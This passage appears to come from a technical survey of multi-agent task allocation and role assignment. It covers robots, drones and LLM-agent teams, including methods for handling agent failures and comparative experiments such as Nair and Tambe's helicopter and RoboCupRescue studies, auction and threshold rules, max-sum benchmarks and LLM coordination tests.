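Some of these methods also learn the roles. *CORD* (2025) argues that roles defined in advance require prior knowledge and don't carry over well to new situations. Its method aims to assign roles in teams that include unfamiliar agents. A learned role is usually a list of numbers that influences an agent's behaviour, so it has no name or written duties.

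Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in methods that infer an agent's role from its past behaviour. Suppose two drones start side by side and there are two fires. Their pasts are almost identical, so they receive the same role and fly to the same fire. *R3DM* instead links roles to what the agents will do next. It gives an extra reward when knowing an agent's role makes its future actions and observations easier to predict. For example, the reward applies if a drone has a 50% chance of being at the northern fire in general but a 90% chance given its role, because the role then distinguishes it from its teammate.

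R3DM raised the win rate by up to 20% over earlier methods in simulated battles from the computer game StarCraft. The designer still chooses the number of roles. These tests measure how well agents divide up work but don't cover how well they prepare for the loss of a particular teammate.

Losing agents during a mission can disrupt learning. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) tested this with simulated firefighting. When agents could leave partway through, rewards fell sharply and learning became unstable. When results were bad, a standard learning method couldn't separate the effects of its own decisions from those of the change in the team.

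A more recent system copes much better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained one policy for drone teams of different sizes that collect data from ground sensors. Each drone chooses its actions based on the nearest sensors that still need a visit and the nearest working teammates. The policy ignores missing drones, so it can continue with a smaller team. More training runs used small teams than large ones, because large teams produce more experience at each step. This worked better than using all team sizes equally often.

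The drones remained effective after permanent losses, but training with such losses gave no consistent benefit. Recovery was fairly easy in de Souza Lamenza and colleagues' setup, because every surviving drone learned of a loss at once and any drone could visit any sensor. In terms of the helicopter example, q was close to 1 and no role was critical. Training for failure may still help when losses can go unnoticed or only some agents can take over.

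Another option is to prepare for badly timed failures instead of likely ones. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains teams against an opponent that chooses which agent malfunctions and when. The faulty agent then acts at random or as harmfully as possible. This training made teams more robust in four kinds of simulation.

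The designer has to decide how much damage the opponent may do, instead of specifying a failure rate. If the opponent can destroy one helicopter and nobody can replace it, the team should send two scouts, because four transports will then arrive. If the opponent can destroy two, the team should send three scouts. A team trained this way will be too cautious if failures are rare and happen at harmless moments.

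### Roles and failures in language-model teams

In some recent systems, a trained model assigns roles to LLM agents. In *TRINITY* (2025), a coordinator chooses a language model at each turn and gives it one of three roles: a Thinker plans, a Worker carries out a step, and a Verifier checks the result. The work ends when a Verifier accepts the answer. The coordinator can respond to a failure without having predicted it, by assigning another Worker after a bad result.

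The model in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) writes a whole plan that specifies each subtask, the agent that will do it and the earlier results that agent may see. Because reinforcement learning rewards the model for plans that work, the model can learn not to give an agent the kind of subtask that agent often gets wrong, without anyone estimating how often the agent fails.

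*ExRole* (2026) identifies functions that recur in records of earlier teamwork and turns them into roles with their own instructions. It also uses these roles to decide which agent deserves credit for a result and which parts of the model to train.

Other language-model teams respond to failures as they occur. In *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026), a monitoring program accompanies each agent. The program has the agent's work checked against the role's requirements and requests corrections. If the agent keeps failing or doesn't reply in time, another agent creates a replacement with refined instructions.

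Lee and colleagues tested this on software development, among other tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini. When they shut down agents at random, accuracy on programs with graphical interfaces fell from 75.3% to 71.1%. The best competing system's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 48.0%.

They also measured the share of affected agents that the system identified, which corresponds to one part of q. It was 100% for agents that had been shut down, 84% for agents with corrupted instructions and 82% for agents with corrupted output, so detection was reliable enough for later repair to work well. Repair also disrupts other roles less here than in the helicopter mission, because the system can create a new agent instead of taking one from another role. But the measure doesn't count false alarms, so it doesn't show how often the system replaced agents that were working properly.

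## Experiments that compare the methods

Planning for failure takes more modelling and computation than the other methods, so it is worthwhile only if it produces clearly better assignments. Nair and Tambe tested whether it does in the helicopter mission and in a simulated disaster. Few other tests run methods from different families on the same problem, and most of those that do assume that no agent fails.

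### Three allocations for the helicopters

Nair and Tambe compared three ways to divide the helicopters among the scouting and transport parties. The first, constraint optimisation, ignored crashes. The second used a planning model that included crashes but assumed every agent could see everything. The full RMTDP also allowed for transports that miss a crash or a signal.

| Method | Four helicopters | Six helicopters |
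|---|---|---|
| constraint optimisation | 1 scout on route 3, 3 transports | 1 scout on route 3, 5 transports |
| crashes, full observation | 2 scouts on route 2, 2 transports | 2 scouts on route 1, 4 transports |
| full RMTDP | 2 scouts on route 2, 2 transports | 2 scouts on route 1, 1 on route 2, 3 transports |

Route 3 is the shortest and route 1 is the safest. With six helicopters, the RMTDP allocation added a third scout in case the transports failed to notice that the other two scouts had crashed.

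Nair and Tambe report that an average of 3.498 transports arrived when the RMTDP used the correct probabilities. When its failure rate for route 1 was wrong by 25%, the average fell to 2.554. Constraint optimisation averaged 1.997 in both cases, because its allocation doesn't depend on the failure rates. The error cut the RMTDP's lead over constraint optimisation by almost two thirds.

The average of 3.498 arrivals doesn't fit the allocation. If three of the six helicopters scout, and scouts can't become transports, at most three transports can arrive. The figure may include scouts that reached the destination, or it may belong to a different allocation, so the size of the lead is less certain than it appears.

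The scores also came from the model that the RMTDP used for planning, because the researchers no longer had access to the mission simulator. If an allocation maximises the expected reward in a model, no other allocation can score higher in that model. The results show how much reward a planner could lose by ignoring crashes if the model is accurate, but they don't test its accuracy.

### A fairer baseline

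Nair and Tambe wrote the rewards for the constraint baseline themselves. Each additional transport earned the same large reward, and each additional scout earned one based on the length of its route. They also required at least one scout. Under these rewards, sending a second scout offered no advantage, and without the requirement the optimiser might not have sent any.

A designer could have used expected values instead. In the simplified mission without replacements, the optimiser would send two scouts, the best choice, instead of one if the reward for each division of the team equalled its expected arrivals. In the full mission, a table of the RMTDP's values for all 84 allocations would eliminate the difference. But the designer would first have to calculate those values, which is most of the work that the RMTDP search does.

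Simpler expected values would recover only part of the loss. Suppose each scouting party has a separate reward linking it to the transport party, equal to the number of transports times the chance that a scout survives on that route. One scout on each of three routes then appears to be worth 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 arrivals, because the sum counts the same transports three times. The optimiser would choose this allocation, which actually gives 2.625 expected arrivals.

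The planning model with full observation also indicates what would remain, since it includes crashes. With four helicopters, it produced the same allocation as the RMTDP, so allowing for missed observations did not improve the allocation. With six, its allocation had one fewer scout than the RMTDP's, and Nair and Tambe found that fewer transports arrived.

The loss from ignoring crashes also depends on how dangerous the routes are. Nair and colleagues (2003) found that if route 3 was safe enough, the best use of six helicopters was one scout on that route and five transports, which is what the constraint baseline chose.

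### Fires, ambulances and human experts

The disaster-rescue test is stronger evidence because a separate program, the RoboCupRescue simulator, scored the allocations. Five fire engines and five ambulances had to put out two fires and rescue five trapped civilians. The ambulances could not start rescuing people at a fire until it was out.

Nair and Tambe compared the RMTDP with the full-observation model, their own reactive team RescueISI (which had come third in a 2001 competition) and three human experts. The experts were researchers at the same university who knew the simulator. They had unlimited time and knew that deaths counted first and building damage second.

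In one setting, five civilians were divided between the two fires, and the four possible splits, from 4-1 to 1-4, were equally likely. Over 40 runs, an average of 1.95 civilians died with the RMTDP's allocation and 2.55 with one expert's. Another expert's allocation did almost as well as the RMTDP's. Building damage was almost the same for every allocation, and slightly lower with the experts' allocations.

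In the other setting, four civilians were at fire 1 and one at fire 2 in 80% of cases, and the numbers were reversed in the rest. Over 20 runs, deaths averaged 1.54 for the RMTDP, 1.98 for the full-observation model and 3.52 for RescueISI. The differences in deaths between the RMTDP and the experts were statistically significant in both settings.

The allocations for the case with four civilians at fire 1 help explain the result:

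| Allocator | Engines at fire 1 | Engines at fire 2 | Ambulances at fire 1 | Ambulances at fire 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMTDP | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Experts 1 and 2, full observation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| RescueISI | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

All three experts sent one ambulance per civilian, but a lone ambulance couldn't complete its rescue. Expert 3 also left a single engine at fire 2, and the fire spread to other parts of the city.

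RescueISI's poor result was partly due to the test's set-up. Its ambulances went to the nearest civilians, a rule that had worked fairly well in competitions because the ambulances usually started far apart. Here they all started at the same centre, so they all went to the same fire. A small change to the rule, such as limiting the number of ambulances per fire, might have saved many of the civilians. The test included no auction, constraint solver or coalition method, so it doesn't show how the RMTDP compares with them in this disaster.

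In an earlier rescue test with seven fire engines, five ambulances and seven civilians, Nair and colleagues checked whether the model could rank allocations correctly. The model rated the top four allocations as nearly equal, so the researchers compared the best with the fifth and with one predicted to do badly. The simulator results matched the predicted order: six civilians survived under the best allocation, four under the fifth and two under the last. Building damage was 0.10%, 1.42% and 8.18% respectively. The comparison covers only three allocations, but it tests the model more directly than the helicopter results do.

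### How wrong can the probabilities be?

Nair and Tambe also gave the planner wrong probabilities and scored its allocations with the original ones. In the helicopter mission, the failure rate for route 1 could be up to 15% too low or 10% too high without changing the result. With larger errors, the planner sent too few scouts or too many. Its allocations still did better than the constraint baseline across the tested range of 25% either way.

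The rescue results were less robust. If the planner overestimated by 20% or more how fast fires spread, it concentrated the engines on one fire, and as many civilians died as with RescueISI's allocation. As many died if it overestimated by 15% or more how fast civilians' health declined, because it gave up on some of them. Underestimating that decline by 5% led it to send one ambulance per civilian, as the experts had done. Underestimating how fast fires spread made no difference.

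A moderate error in a probability can therefore remove the whole advantage over a simple reactive team. The effect depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low, so a designer who is unsure of it should test the plan with values above and below it.

### Rules for replacing a lost scout

In their 2003 comparison of replacement rules, Nair and colleagues found that STEAM's rule worked well when crashes were rare or the replacement penalty was low, and that the rule adapted from robot football did better otherwise. They varied the penalty from 0 to 20 with a crash probability of 0.1, then the crash probability from 0 to 0.2 with a penalty of 12. They report similar results for other starting allocations.

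To find where STEAM lost performance, the researchers improved its response to one crash at a time. The version with a better response to the third crash outperformed both STEAM and the football rule. With five time steps, this approach requires comparing 2^5 = 32 policies for each crash, instead of the benchmark's 32,768. A designer can therefore look for the weakest part of a rule before running a full search.

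As with the helicopter results, this comparison is limited because the model both chose the improvements and scored them. The football rule was also designed for players who swap positions, so its results here are little evidence of how well it works in football.

### Robot systems compared on paper

Gerkey and Matarić compared six robot systems by analysing their algorithms instead of running them. In the table, m is the number of robots and n is the number of tasks. The entries show how the work grows with m and n, not exact counts.

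| System | Computation per robot | Messages | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLIANCE | mn per round | m per round | at least half |
| BLE | mn per round | mn per round | half |
| M+ | mn per round | mn per round | half |
| MURDOCH | constant for a bidder, m for the auctioneer, per task | m per task | a third |
| Dias and Stentz's auctions | same as MURDOCH | m per task | at least a third |
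| Chaimowicz and colleagues' role assignment | same as MURDOCH | m per task | at least a third |

The first three systems assign all the available tasks together and can reassign them later. The last three hold a separate auction for each task as it appears. Of these, MURDOCH never reassigns a task, while the other two sometimes do and can therefore get better results.

The systems have similar guarantees because they all rely on the greedy rule or something close to it, though their designers describe them very differently. ALLIANCE gives robots levels of "impatience", BLE has them broadcast their scores, and M+ uses auctions. Readers can therefore learn little about the quality of a system's assignments from whether it is called an auction.

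ALLIANCE needs fewer messages because each robot estimates its teammates' abilities instead of asking for their scores. With 10 robots and 20 tasks, it uses roughly 10 messages per round instead of 200. The comparison leaves out the extra computation for these estimates and assumes that every message arrives.

The guarantees describe the worst case, and Gerkey and Matarić note that average performance may be quite different. For teams of fewer than about 200 robots, they suggest that broadcasting all the scores and computing the best assignment is probably better than running a distributed auction. An auction usually needs fewer messages, but in a small team speed matters more than the number of messages.

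### Auctions against simpler rules

Kalra and Martinoli's *A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation* (2006) tested whether auctions are worth the communication they need. Simulated robots had to reach events that appeared at random in an area 100 units square. The auction first matched the free robot and unassigned event that were closest together. Under the simpler threshold rule, robots sent no messages, and each went to its nearest event if that event was close enough.

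With accurate positions, the auction handled more events with less travel, because two robots were less likely to go to the same place. Once the typical error in the robots' positions exceeded about 8 units, the auction no longer handled more events, but it still reduced travel if there were at least as many robots as events. Kalra and Martinoli conclude that without accurate information, auctions are usually not worth the extra computation and communication.

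Limited radio range was less of a problem. Teams of 10, 20 and 40 robots handled as many events as with unlimited range, even when an average of only 2, 6 and 15 robots, respectively, took part in each auction. The best candidates for an event are usually near it, and so near each other. This may not hold for roles that depend on skill, because the two best welders could be at opposite ends of a site.

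*Comparing Market and Token Based Coordination* (Xu, Scerri and Sycara, 2006) compares an auction method with a token method, the approach that LA-DCOP uses, in one abstract simulator. Both methods worked across a range of problems, but their performance and trade-offs varied greatly with the type of problem. Doing better in one simulator is therefore a poor guide to which method will work best elsewhere.

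### Shared rescue benchmarks

The RoboCupRescue simulator later became a common test for constraint solvers. In *RMASBench* (2013), Kleiner, Farinelli and colleagues noted that there were no well-defined, realistic benchmarks for constraint optimisation, task allocation or coalition formation, and built one in which fire brigades decide which fires to fight.

Their main test had 12 brigades and three initial fires on a map of Kobe. It compared max-sum with two versions of the local search method DSA. In the reduced version, only brigades that could work on the same fire exchanged messages, and each brigade considered fewer fires. The table gives averages over 30 runs of 300 steps:

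| Measure | DSA | Reduced DSA | Max-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| step at which all fires were out | 274 | 299 | 135 |
| buildings that caught fire | 1,133 | 1,110 | 168 |
| messages per step | 8,853 | 143 | 3,767 |
| data per step (bytes) | 70,826 | 1,145 | 99,880 |
| constraint checks | 240 | 341 | 263,608 |

With max-sum, 85% fewer buildings caught fire than with ordinary DSA, but max-sum needed about 1,100 times as many constraint checks. Part of the difference in damage arises because a slightly better assignment at the start can stop a fire that would otherwise spread to hundreds of buildings. The 299 steps for reduced DSA probably mean that it never put out all the fires before the runs ended.

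Pujol-Gonzalez, Cerquides and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Inter-Team Task Allocation in RoboCup Rescue*, greatly reduced the computation that max-sum needs. If 12 brigades can each choose among 10 fires, a function that covers all of them has 10^12 combinations. But the value of fighting a fire depends only on how many brigades go there, so the program can sort the brigades' preferences instead of checking every combination. The value of sending n brigades to a fire is

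v × n − κ × max(0, n − t)^γ,

where v is the fire's importance, t is the number of brigades that can work there efficiently, and κ and γ set the penalty for crowding. If v = 10, t = 3, κ = 5 and γ = 2, three brigades are worth 30, four are worth 35 and five are worth 30, so a fifth brigade should go elsewhere. A separate cost accounts for distance and blocked roads.

Binary max-sum also coordinated fire brigades with police who clear roads. Without coordination, a police patrol might clear the nearest blockade while a more distant blockade kept every brigade away from a fire. Binary max-sum did up to 2.5 times better than other leading constraint methods. However, those methods used a standard version of the problem, so part of the gain may come from the better model rather than the solver. *Effective Multi-Robot Spatial Task Allocation using Model Approximations* (2016) points out that designing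 utility functions for several teams takes a lot of knowledge about the problem.

These two benchmark studies compare constraint solvers with each other. Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues considered coalition formation impractical for large rescues because the number of possible coalitions grows exponentially. A later test compared a coalition method with constraint solvers on problems generated from the rescue simulator. The method, S-CTS, is a simplified, parallel version of the cluster-based coalition method CCF. It performed at most 10% worse than binary max-sum and DSA but was up to 100 times faster. That can be a good trade-off in an emergency, where a late answer may be useless.

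Competition teams often did well with simpler combinations of methods. According to *A Receding Horizon Scheduling Approach for Search & Rescue Scenarios* (2020), winning teams such as MRL clustered the fires and victims by location, then used the Hungarian method to assign agents to the clusters. This suggests that optimal one-to-one assignment can be useful even in a problem that doesn't strictly fit it, although winning also depends on how well agents carry out their tasks.

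### Four approaches to one coalition problem

The broadest recent comparison is in *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* (Martin, Butler and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method puts robots and tasks into small clusters, finds the best assignment within each, then forms new clusters and repeats. Robots always stay in the same cluster as their current task, so the total value never falls.

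The test had 50 robots of three types and 25 tasks, with at most three robots per task. Some tasks became disproportionately more valuable with a larger team. The figures are percentages of the best solution that any method found:

| Method | After 0.1 seconds | After 0.5 seconds | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| clustering, guided by distance and capability | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| clustering at random | 87.4 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
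| simulated annealing | 82.7 | 91.4 | 97.8 |
| group auction | no result | no result | 96.0 |
| hedonic game | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 |

Simulated annealing changes one team at a time and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a local optimum. The group auction was slow because it evaluated every possible team before the bidding began. Fifty robots can form 20,875 teams of up to three, so there were more than half a million combinations of team and task to evaluate.

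In the hedonic game, each robot joined the team to which it added the most value. This basic version had the same problem as GRAPE on tasks that need several robots at once, so Pair-GRAPE-S might have done much better.

The auction's score had a standard deviation of zero across the 100 tests, although it should vary from one problem to another. This suggests that the researchers ran the methods 100 times on a single problem, so the ranking could change with a different set of tasks. Tests on 500 smaller problems, each with 10 robots and five tasks, provide better evidence for clustering. Both versions found the exact optimum at least 99% of the time.

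Martin and colleagues assume that every team's value is known and certain. Their results therefore show which methods search well, but not which would work best if a robot broke down.

### Comparisons with language-model agents

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) compares LLM agents with standard assignment methods. The agents had to divide up a set of goals without negotiating. When several agents wanted the same goal, either a fixed rule gave priority to the lowest-numbered agent or the language model decided who got it.

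The teams would have needed 13.17 steps on average with the optimal assignment, while a greedy method without a language model took 16.11. The two best models, both versions of Gemma 4, took 13.74 and 13.78 steps, which closed about 80% of that gap. Two Llama models did worse than the greedy method. With all seven models, teams took fewer steps when the language model settled conflicts than when the fixed rule did, and the difference ranged from 0.28 to 2.76 steps.

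The greedy and optimal figures came from a separate study, so small differences may not be meaningful. All seven models were open-weight, and stronger models might come closer to the optimum. As with the constraint problems, an ordinary program given the agents' costs would find the optimum almost instantly.

Other studies use narrower comparisons:

- *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) has three agents negotiate who will do each of ten tasks, and compares them with a single model that has all the information. The single model can fail too, so it isn't a reliable measure of the best possible result.
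- *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) ran 400 trials per condition and compared its method with random and greedy grouping and three ways of prompting the models. It didn't include an auction or a constraint solver.
- *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a benchmark with bargaining, auction and task-allocation problems. Each type of problem has its own optimal solution, so the benchmark can show how far agents fall short, but not whether an auction would beat bargaining on the same task.

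No published test seems to compare an auction, a constraint solver and coalition formation on the same tasks in LLM teams. The same gap exists for robots that can fail, since Nair and Tambe's test with failures included only one rival family of methods, and Martin and colleagues, who compared several families, did not include failures. Designers therefore still have to rely partly on argument when they choose a method. For example, *Distributed Resource Selection for Self-Organising Cloud-Edge Systems* (2025) names constraint optimisation and auctions as the two common options for its problem, and gives three reasons for choosing the auction method CBBA.
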